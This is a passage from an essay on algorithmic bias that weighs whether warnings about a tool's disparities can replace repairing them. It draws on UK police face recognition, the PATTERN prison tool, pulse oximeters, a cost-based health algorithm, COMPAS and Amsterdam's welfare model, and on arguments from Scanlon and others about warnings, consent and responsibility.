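The phrases "some" investigators and "a small number" of cases don't give a failure rate, so the safeguards may still usually work. The published accounts don't say how many people the bias has affected. A count may not be possible, because police don't always record their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-recognition software. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, so some people at risk of a false match should not have been in the database.

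According to CaraComp, the inspectors also reported that forces made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. If that figure measures the same thing as the figures in the council's documents, it is far above the 14 percent under the stricter setting and also above the earlier 56 percent. The current threshold is secret, but the police have almost certainly not gone back to the stricter setting they dropped.

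The data regulator also found weaknesses when it audited five police forces in 2026. The forces complied less well with the rules for these searches than with those for live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The regulator told forces to check that their systems were accurate and take steps against bias.

Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, responded that the police remained committed to using the searches responsibly, and was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities".

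### The replacement

In December 2025, the Home Office planned to start operational tests of Idemia's new algorithm early in 2026 and expected it to be in use that year. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, said that forces would be able to introduce it "from next year". The replacement was still not in use more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias. At the usual rate, forces would by then have made around 600,000 searches since lowering the threshold again.

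The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as "without bias". Its *Summary* (2025) of the tests says only that the algorithm has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. The old software also had a setting, 0.85, at which the differences in false positives were too small to be statistically significant. If the new algorithm keeps its accuracy on the pictures police actually have, they will have less reason to lower the threshold. But the *Summary* leaves later changes to the settings to the police, "as a matter of operational policy", and a change of that kind ended the last repair.

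The government also proposed legislation in November 2026 under which an independent watchdog would oversee police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. These technologies would have to pass independent tests for bias. In extreme cases, a court could order a force that broke the rules to stop using a system. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

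The announcement doesn't limit how large a disparity can be or set a deadline for fixing one. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

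### Yearly reviews of a US prison tool

The US Justice Department has been much more open about PATTERN, which scores federal prisoners' risk of reoffending. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners can earn credits towards earlier release by taking part in courses and other activities. They can normally use the credits only if PATTERN puts them in the minimum or low risk category. The same law requires the department to review the tool every year, look for unwarranted differences between demographic groups, and publish the results.

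The review published in December 2021 found that PATTERN overstated the general risk of reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with White prisoners. For violent reoffending, it understated the risk for some minority groups. In 2022 the department corrected scoring errors and moved the cut-offs between risk categories. It expected the new cut-offs to place more Black and Hispanic prisoners in the lower categories. Later reviews have continued to report racial differences in prediction.

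A prisoner whom PATTERN wrongly places in the medium category can miss out on release to supervision up to a year early, as well as time in a halfway house or at home. The reviews measure only errors in prediction, so it isn't clear how many extra days people have spent in prison because of those differences.

A warning couldn't have done much for these prisoners either. The category largely decides who can use the credits, so staff don't weigh the score against other evidence as a judge might. A prisoner in a higher category can petition the warden, but otherwise only a change to the tool or its cut-offs will help.

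### Pulse oximeters

Doctors use readings from a pulse oximeter, a medical device, much as they use the output of a machine-learning model. The device clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and the readings tend to be too high for people with darker skin, so a patient who is short of oxygen can appear to be fine.

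By 1990, researchers had reported that pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen level in blood, were less accurate in Black patients. The problem got wide attention only during the Covid-19 pandemic, when Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*. They compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of the same patients' blood. At a Michigan hospital, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96 percent, the blood test showed a level below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients.

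The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned doctors and the public in February 2021, advising doctors to pay more attention to changes in a patient's readings than to any single reading. This was more useful than the warning British officers received, because a doctor who doubts a reading can order a blood test. But the test is slower and more painful, and doctors can't tell from the warning which patients need it.

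In January 2025, almost four years later, the FDA proposed stricter testing standards. Under its earlier guidance, manufacturers could test an oximeter on as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin. In the new draft, the agency called for about 150 people with a much wider range of skin tones. The draft isn't binding, and it doesn't remove inaccurate devices from hospitals.

Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility*, studied Covid-19 patients whose oxygen had probably fallen low enough for treatment before their oximeter showed it. Doctors recognised Black patients' eligibility at a rate 29 percent lower than White patients'. The data run from March 2020 to November 2021, covering months before and after the warning. They show how the fault can harm patients, but not how much harm an earlier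 repair would have prevented.

### Did the warnings replace repairs?

The British case comes closest to using safeguards in place of a fix. The police had a fix that worked, gave it up, and defended the remaining bias by pointing to human review. It is harder to say whether they gave up the fix because they had human review, since the council's documents give the loss of leads as the reason. Forces that wanted those leads badly enough might have given up the fix even without safeguards to point to.

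Publishing the results doesn't seem to have sped up the fix either, though it probably did for the companies in *Gender Shades*. The Home Office had already bought the new algorithm when it released the results, and its introduction was then delayed. Publication did lead to an inspection. Without the inspection, people outside the police would have had only the Home Office's assurance that officers checked every match.

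The American cases give less support to the fear that disclosing bias will replace fixing it. The Justice Department changed PATTERN's cut-offs within months of publishing an unfavorable review. Oximeters had been less accurate on dark skin for at least thirty years before the FDA's warning, so the warning can hardly explain why nobody had fixed them. In both cases the repairs were partial and slow, but they might well have been slower if the disparities had stayed hidden.

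Three cases can't show how often warnings replace repairs, particularly when all three are well known because they are striking. A hospital that finds a disparity, tells its doctors and retrains the model within a month is unlikely to make the news, and a disparity that a company finds and keeps secret won't be reported at all. To estimate how often warnings replace repairs, researchers would have to list tools with known disparities before learning what happened to them, and then follow every one.

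## Which disparities can be fixed, and which can only be disclosed?

British police chiefs had a fix for a disparity but abandoned it. Developers more often argue that no fix exists, so they can only disclose the disparity. They are sometimes right, depending largely on what causes the disparity, and a model's error rates alone don't show the cause.

A model can do badly for a group because its developer built it badly, or because the available information reveals little about that group. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, express this as an equation. For any group, a model's average squared error is the sum of three parts:

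error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

A developer could train the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of records. Statistical bias is the distance between the average of those models' predictions and the best possible prediction. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next, and it tends to be large for groups with few records. Irreducible error is the error that even a perfect model would make, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. More data and better training can reduce bias and variance, but irreducible error falls only if the developer gives the model different information about each patient.

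The table matches the main causes of disparities with repairs that could work. It draws mostly on Petersen and colleagues but adds differing base rates as a cause.

| Cause | A sign of it | A repair that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data from a group | Results for the group keep improving as the developer adds records | Collect more records, or use a simpler model |
| A bad prediction target | Another measure of the same need ranks people differently | Predict something closer to what matters |
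| Unreliable labels | Experts who recheck a sample of cases disagree with the records | Relabel the cases with a better test |
| Less informative measurements | The gap remains when the developer trains on that group alone | Measure something else as well |
| Different base rates | The outcome is more common in one group, even in sound records | Choose which error rates to equalise, and make the model more accurate |

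The same disclosure can cover disparities with different causes. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study of chest X-rays in which models generally did better for women when the training data included more women. But for some diseases, including collapsed lung, a model trained only on women still did worse for women than for men, possibly because breast tissue hides part of the image. The label "less accurate for women" would be true in both cases, but more X-rays of women could fix only the disparity caused by too little data.

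The number of records is also a poor guide because a group's results can improve when the model trains on fewer of its records. When Petersen and some of the same colleagues trained a model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, replacing some of the men's scans with women's slightly improved results for both sexes.

Wrong labels are harder to deal with because they affect the test as well as the model. If the errors are random, the model can look worse than it is, because the test marks some of its correct answers wrong. Systematic errors can hide a disparity completely. If doctors often miss a disease in women, a model that learns to miss it too will agree with the records and appear accurate. A developer might therefore disclose a gap that doesn't exist and overlook a real one. Better labels can help. Petersen and colleagues cite researchers who greatly reduced the differences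 in skin-disease models' performance across skin colours by training the models further on diagnoses confirmed by biopsy.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

The best-known successful repair was to the commercial health-care algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that gives extra care to those with complex needs. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of those at or above the 55th.

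At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for instance, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they faced barriers to getting care, and distrust or bias when they got it. A model card reporting how well the algorithm predicted costs for each race would have shown almost no disparity.

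Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model.

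The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with illness, which reduced the bias by 86 percent. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary from a health-care research foundation, explains that the bias was measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score. The reduction was calculated from records and doesn't show how many more Black patients got extra care.

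Doctors could have corrected for the original scores, since they decided about most of the patients and could see more of each patient's history. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illnesses instead would have produced 26.9 percent. Nobody had warned the doctors about the bias, and a warning might have helped, but the Black share of enrolled patients would have had to rise by 7.7 percentage points to match the result from the new target, predicted illnesses.

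This repair was relatively easy because the fault came from one decision by the developer, and the hospital already had the data to change it. But it took outsiders to find the problem, because the whole industry was predicting cost and the algorithm worked by that measure.

### What different base rates rule out

Some disparities remain even if the target and the data are sound. When ProPublica reported that COMPAS gave more false alarms for Black defendants, the company replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for either group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that both were correct, and that the gap in false alarms follows from the label being equally reliable whenever the two groups reoffend at different rates. In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended within two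 years.

The proof is a single identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend whom the model flags anyway.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the model fails to flag.

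A group's false positive rate can be calculated from the share who reoffend (p), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV). The correctly flagged share of the group is p × (1−FNR). For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share. Dividing that by 1−p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

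If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both of these invented groups:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Don't reoffend, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

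Chouldechova also calculates how such a difference would affect sentences. If judges gave everyone with a high-risk label an extra year, people who would never have reoffended would serve an average of 4.8 extra months in the first group and 2.1 in the second.

A developer could equalise the false positive rates by using a higher threshold for the first group. But the model would then miss more of that group's reoffenders, and the share of people labelled high-risk who go on to reoffend would differ between the groups. All three rates cannot be equal unless the base rates match or the model is never wrong when it flags someone. Otherwise, at least one gap remains, and the developer can only choose which one and disclose it.

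A better model can still shrink the gap. If the model improved until PPV was 0.9 and FNR was 0.1 in both groups, the false positive rates would be 10 and 4 percent. The difference would fall from 23 percentage points to 6, and both groups would be better off. So the identity is a good reason to reject a demand for equality on every measure, but it doesn't justify leaving a weak model as it is.

The base rates may also be partly wrong, because courts can't observe reoffending directly. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ by more than the true ones, and part of the disparity will come from mislabelled data.

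### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam had to choose between measures when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began designing the model in 2019 and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and any earlier benefits, but not nationality, sex or age.

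The city let journalists examine the model and ran their tests on its confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
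| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of Dutch applicants were worth investigating, according to the city's labels. With base rates that far apart, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't equalise all four measures.

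The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model, giving applications that deserved investigation more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and doing the reverse for other applications. In tests, this nearly eliminated the gap in that share between Western and non-Western applicants, but widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not checked.

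Then the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, the reverse of the original pattern. It also flagged more people than the city wanted and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, stopped the pilot. He later explained that he would have found a biased model very difficult to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

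This failure is weaker evidence than it first appears that the bias was unfixable. The model flagged too many people partly because more than half of its training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could easily have corrected the excess flagging. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, because the model would have wrongly flagged few applicants of each kind in a pilot of that size. The project manager wanted about 12 more months to work on it.

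The labels may have been a deeper problem. The city admitted that deciding what was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgment, and new weights can't correct a caseworker's mistaken judgment. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020 that gave the city some warning of this. The researcher concluded that fairness formulas don't always work as intended, and that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

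Dropping the model did not make the process fair either. The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. It went back to relying on them and has postponed a promised report on their biases several times.

The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. But it still includes a claim, written before the pilot's results, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Readers of a disclosure need to know when someone last tested its claims, particularly if it reports that a disparity has been fixed.

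A city can also try to change the base rates. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues for addressing the deeper causes of discrimination rather than applying "some optimization on top", and suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it. For example, if simpler forms lead applicants to make fewer mistakes, any model or caseworker has less to get wrong.

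### When the best possible model is unequal

A faultless model can perform unequally across groups for reasons other than base rates. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider an ideal model that always gives the true probability of an outcome, given everything in a person's record. They prove that its average performance will generally differ between groups whose circumstances differ, even with unlimited and representative data.

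Suppose the best possible model misdiagnoses 5 percent of patients with one illness and 30 percent of patients with several, because overlapping symptoms are hard to tell apart. In group A, 80 percent of patients have only one illness, so the model misdiagnoses 10 percent of the group. In group B, where poverty has left more people with several illnesses, only 50 percent have just one, so the model misdiagnoses 17.5 percent. A doctor reading the model card would see a large disparity, even though the model treats patients with the same symptoms alike and no retraining could improve it.

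Pfohl and colleagues propose checking for this by reweighting the whole population until its mix of cases matches group B's, then comparing the error rates again. In the example, the reweighted population also has an error rate of 17.5 percent, so the mix of cases accounts for the whole gap.

In a test of the method on US census data, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and differences in their recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups. Those differences explained less when the model predicted who had public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same characteristics were related to coverage differently in different groups and that a better model was possible.

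However, Pfohl and colleagues point out that a badly built model can also pass the check if it is equally bad for similar people in every group. They also assume that the labels are unbiased and measure the right thing. The health-care algorithm could have done well on such a check, because people with the same score went on to cost about the same.

The case for disclosure is strongest when the model is the best possible one, because the developer has nothing left to fix in it. But patients in group B are still misdiagnosed more often, whoever is at fault, and the hospital might reduce those errors by giving people with several illnesses an extra blood test or scan. The results would also give the developer new information to train on, so "the best possible model" means only the best with the measurements available now.

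### Repairs aimed at the wrong group

Rebalancing the training data by sex doesn't always close a gap in a model's performance between men and women. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers tried this with a chest X-ray model and it didn't work. Other researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as clues to disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women. When they balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model did equally well for both sexes.

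Alloula and colleagues recreated the problem in four image and text datasets and trained 306 models. In the X-ray version, they arranged the training images so that patients with a pacemaker usually had fluid around the lungs and those without one usually didn't. This pattern held for 95 percent of one sex and 80 percent of the other in the training images, but it was useless as a clue in the test images.

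They then applied four standard repair methods, varying which groups each method protected. Protecting the groups that showed the gap, such as men and women, made overall performance worse than no repair in 10 of 16 experiments. Protecting groups defined by both the false clue and the diagnosis usually improved it. This also worked better for the group that the model served worst. In one set of results, accuracy for that group was 70.5 percent with no repair, 69.4 percent with a repair based on the visible gap, and 77.9 percent with one based on the false clue.

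The researchers knew which clue was false because they had put it there, whereas a hospital would have to find it and then label thousands of images. They also studied only this one kind of fault, so rebalancing by sex may still work when the disparity comes from a shortage of records from women. But their results mean that a failed repair is poor evidence that a disparity can't be fixed, since the developer may have targeted the wrong group.

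A repair could also narrow the gap between races or between sexes by moving the harm to a smaller group, such as Black women. Figures in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) seem at first to confirm that this happens. In 69.9 percent of the cases where a repair had reduced a gap by race or by sex in US census data, the results for combinations of race and sex got worse on at least one measure.

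But the same thing happened in 55.0 percent of cases when Tomar reran an unrepaired model with a different random starting point and sample. Most of the remaining difference came from one method, which sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates. That method reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. It mostly made the model worse for everyone, known as levelling down, rather than moving harm from one group to another.

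One effect was still more common under the threshold method than in the reruns. When results for combinations of groups got worse under that method, the worst-served combination changed 73.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent for the reruns. A warning written before a repair may therefore be about the wrong people afterwards. The high rate for the reruns is just as troubling, because it suggests that retraining a model without trying to repair it could also make its warning out of date.

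### Disparities that standard categories miss

Developers can disclose only the disparities they look for, and they mostly look at sex, age and race. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used software to look for other groups. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, then used the software to sort the test images into 15 clusters of similar cases.

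| Range across groups | Standard groups | Clusters found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Share of enlarged hearts detected | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |

The standard groups included ones based on demographics, other illnesses and how the X-ray was taken. The model detected enlarged hearts at nearly the same rate in men (48 percent) and women (46 percent). The clusters were more closely related to the direction of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices than to who the patient was.

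The comparison somewhat exaggerates what the usual categories miss. The program used the model's own predictions to form the clusters, so it could group images that the model nearly always called positive. In the least accurate cluster, the model detected 98 percent of enlarged hearts but cleared only 2 percent of healthy ones, about what one would expect from such grouping. Still, the model was unusually bad at ranking patients within that cluster, and other clusters showed large gaps without such an extreme pattern.

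A warning about these disparities would be hard to write. Two of the clusters consisted largely of patients with support devices such as tubes, but the model detected 39 percent of enlarged hearts in one and 15 percent in the other, and Bissoto and colleagues could not identify how the two groups differed. A radiologist can't watch out for a type of patient that nobody can describe. Software might identify new images that belong to a cluster where the model performs poorly and withhold the model's output, which would be a form of deferral. In a proof of concept, the researchers also used the clusters to reduce the disparities during training. So developers may be able to repair some disparities that they can't usefully disclose.

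### Testing the claim that a disparity can't be fixed

A developer who says that a disparity is unfixable should be able to say who tried to fix it. The makers of cost-based health algorithms might have sincerely reported that their algorithms were as fair as they could make them, because they were checking how well the algorithms predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health records. If only the developer has access to this information, "we could not fix it" means only that one team with an interest in the answer failed. Amsterdam's claim is more credible because outsiders could check its work, although the city had mainly tried one method on one pair of groups.

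The cost of attempting a repair, and of continuing it, matters too. Amsterdam spent about €535,000 on a model it had expected to save €2.4 million a year, so another year of work might have been affordable if the model could have been made to work. A repair can also harm other people, as when a lower threshold sends more healthy patients for a biopsy. A company that says a repair is too expensive may be right, but it is also judging how much the affected patients' interests are worth, and it should give the figures so that others can disagree.

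A developer who says a disparity can't be fixed has to say which other measures would differ between groups if it were. For example, the developer may be unable to equalise false positive rates without letting precision or the false negative rate differ, and some people would gladly accept that trade-off.

Suppose a company's sepsis model misses more cases among Black patients. The company has a good argument for disclosing the disparity while it looks for something better if it has doubled its records from Black patients without any improvement, had independent doctors recheck a sample of the diagnoses, and worked out what an additional blood test would cost and how many more cases it would catch. Retraining the model once with different weights would not be enough to support that argument.

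## Does a warning discharge the duty to fix?

The company with the sepsis model has good reason to offer a warning while it looks for a fix. It might also claim that the warning is all it owes. That would be substitution in justification, and there is a reasonable argument for it.

Once a doctor has read a developer's warning that its model misses more sepsis in Black patients, the doctor knows about the problem and can examine the patient, which the developer can't do. So responsibility for the decision passes to the doctor. The developer hasn't deceived anyone, and it doesn't owe anyone a perfect tool. Similarly, people don't usually think a drug company has acted wrongly by selling a medicine with a known side effect, as long as the label lists it.

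Nobody has a duty to provide a perfect tool, but a repair seldom has to be perfect. The maker of the health-care algorithm removed most of its measured bias by changing what the algorithm predicted. A warning on a drug label excuses the manufacturer mainly because the company can't remove the side effect without losing the drug's benefit. If the company could remove the side effect by changing the dye in the pill, the warning would be a poor excuse for not doing so.

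The point about deception holds for the doctors but often not for the patients. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) reports that patients are rarely told when AI has contributed materially to a finding. Honesty also isn't the only duty. A landlord who tells tenants that the stairs are rotten still has to fix them.

That leaves the claim that responsibility passes to whoever reads the warning.

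### Who hears the warning and who bears the risk

In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines town officials who have to dig up hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes because it will otherwise seep into the water supply. They choose a remote new site, put up fences and signs, wet the waste down, cover the trucks, and warn everyone to stay indoors. A few people still breathe in the chemicals and damage their lungs, including a man who never heard the warnings and went for his usual walk, and a woman who heard them, grew curious and climbed the fence.

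Scanlon treats a warning as one safeguard among several, valuable because it helps people avoid harm. He argues that the woman can't complain because the officials had put her in a good position to stay safe, and the warning was only part of that. He rejects what he calls the Forfeiture View, that she can't complain because she knowingly chose the risk. On his account, officials who put up signs but left the trucks uncovered to save money would not have done enough, even for people who had read the signs. A developer that discloses a disparity it could cheaply repair is in much the same position as those officials.

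In a hospital, the doctor is warned about a model's biases but the patient bears the risk, whereas the woman at the fence both received the warning and breathed in the chemicals. It is as though the town's officials had warned only the truck drivers. That might do some good, since the drivers could take more care. But it would give the residents no choice, and nobody could tell a resident with damaged lungs that he had accepted the risk.

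A warning can make a doctor responsible for using the model carelessly, but it can't make the patient responsible for the result. It helps the patient only if it changes what the doctor does, and in the experiments on bail and loans, warnings mostly didn't change people's decisions. When a doctor ignores a warning and misses a diagnosis, the developer can also be to blame for leaving a fault it could have removed.

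Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, changes the example so that the officials must choose between two ways of warning the town. A standard message would reach everyone, but it would make one curious resident go and look at the site. A campaign with vivid pictures would keep her at home, but it would cost more per leaflet and so fail to reach one man, who would take his daily walk. Either way, one person gets a severe lung disease. Voorhoeve expects most people to protect the walker, because the curious resident could have avoided the harm by choosing differently, and cites surveys in which people set priorities this way. A patient whose cancer a model misses is like the walker.

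Voorhoeve also argues that officials should consider how people predictably respond to warnings. If officials know that a message won't stop the curious resident, they can't count it as a benefit to her. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that warnings often fail to change decisions can't call it an unforeseeable accident when a doctor overlooks one.

### Telling the patient

If the warning reaches the wrong person, the hospital could warn the patient too. The legal scholar Bridges (2024) argues in *Race in the Machine* that obstetricians, and doctors generally, should tell patients during informed consent when they rely on AI that probably encodes racial bias. Bridges presents this as a matter of racial justice, because people of color in the United States already have worse health and receive worse care. Disclosure also has practical benefits, according to *Artificial intelligence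 in ultrasound*, because patients who know that AI contributed to a scan are better able to ask questions, get a second opinion and report errors.

These are good reasons to tell patients about the bias, but telling them doesn't replace fixing it. A Black patient who seeks a second opinion because of the warning has to spend time, and perhaps money, making up for a fault that White patients don't have to think about.

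Consent can sometimes change what a hospital may do. Suppose a woman can have her scan read by a model today or by a radiologist next week, and the hospital tells her how many cancers each misses in women like her. If she chooses the quick result, she has little ground to complain about the model's known error rate. Her consent matters here because she understands the risk, bears it herself, and has a decent alternative. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) recommends that doctors respect a patient's refusal of AI when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, and that refusing should not lead to unjustified delay or worse care.

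Patients often have no such alternative. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, contrast a mental health chatbot, which a patient can decline to use, with a sepsis alert built into the hospital's record system, which neither patient nor doctor can usually switch off. They compare features like the alert to sterile practice in an operating room. A hospital has to get these right for everyone and can't make a dirty operating room acceptable by asking patients to sign a form. If a doctor has credible reason to believe that a tool is faulty, they argue, asking for consent doesn't justify using it.

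A rule against using faulty models is too strict if "faulty" includes every model with a disparity, since a model can work less well for one group and still be better than the care that group would otherwise get. In that case, the benefit justifies using the model, and a patient's signature on a consent form adds very little to the justification.

Some people can't consent. Roller and colleagues also tested a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency from ambulance records. It recognised 86 percent of the most urgent cases overall, but only 67 percent when the record gave no age. These figures are rough because about 30 percent of the triage labels were wrong. A patient whose age nobody has managed to record may be unable to discuss the model's error rates. The defendant in *State v. Loomis* could speak for himself and objected to the use of his score, but the judges allowed it.

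In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticise the assumption that people who can see how a system works can hold it to account. They argue that information achieves little if the people who receive it cannot act on it, or if the organisation it exposes doesn't mind the exposure. People who learn of a wrong and then watch it continue may even become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves, like shoppers comparing products. Few patients in intensive care or defendants awaiting sentence can find and interpret information about a model's biases.

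Disclosure can still be useful despite their criticism. A hospital's purchasing department can refuse to buy a model, and companies improved their software after *Gender Shades* even though the people in the photographs had little power over them. But the criticism does mean that a company can't excuse itself by disclosing a bias to someone who can't act on the information.

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, thinks a duty to tell patients when a model is used in their care could make them less safe. Hospitals and developers might use disclosure to avoid accountability, and a doctor who had told the patient could feel free to use a model badly. Hatherley would restrict an unreliable model to a narrow role, or keep it out of the clinic until someone has shown that it works. He responds to the objection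 that this makes the perfect the enemy of the good by saying that hospitals and developers can already reduce many of the risks, for instance by auditing models and testing them silently before use.

He concludes that disclosing these risks to patients is unnecessary, because the risks are either too small to matter or large enough that someone must reduce them before the model reaches patients. But this leaves out the hardest case, in which a disparity is serious, nobody can yet fix it, and the model still helps the patients it serves worst. Those patients could reasonably want to know about the disparity.

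Hatherley also sees a double standard, since nobody requires doctors to tell patients about their own unconscious biases. However, a hospital that tested its doctors and found that one missed far more cancers in Black women would have something definite to tell those women, and so does a developer who has measured a disparity. He adds that experts often distrust algorithms, so a biased model may influence them less than their own prejudices do. That may be true of some judges, but it was not true of the hospital clinicians whom a biased model misled about respiratory failure.

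### Knowing about a bias and leaving it

A company that finds a disparity and leaves it in place seems to behave worse than one that never knew about it. The company that didn't know may have been careless, but the one that did has accepted that certain patients will keep getting worse results, and its warning is evidence that it knew.

The company could reply that this punishes it for honesty, since a rival that avoided testing, or tested and kept quiet, would escape criticism. Moral blame would then give New York employers another reason not to test for bias, on top of the legal reasons they already have.

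Scanlon doesn't discuss this problem, but he distinguishes judging people by the attitudes their conduct reveals from working out what an institution owes to those it affects. What a company knew matters a great deal to how harshly we should judge its managers, but much less to what patients can claim. If the developer could have found and repaired the disparity at a reasonable cost, patients whose sepsis the model misses have the same complaint whether or not anyone measured it.

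A company that publishes a warning deserves credit that a silent rival does not. If the rival chose not to test because it feared the result, its ignorance is no excuse. But the patients of both companies still have a claim to a repair. Once a company's test has found a problem, it can no longer honestly excuse a delay by saying it was unaware, so it has to argue that a repair is too difficult or too expensive.

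Scanlon also believes that people who inflict harm intentionally usually have more to justify than people who fail to prevent it. The officials in his town foresee that the waste may hurt somebody but don't want it to, whereas a judge who sends someone to prison means to punish them. Nobody intends a patient to go untreated when a model misses a tumour. If a biased score contributes to a longer sentence, the error is unintended, but the judge still imposes the extra months in prison deliberately. If Scanlon is right, a disparity that a hospital could excuse for a while with a good warning might be inexcusable in a court.

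### How much a repair may cost

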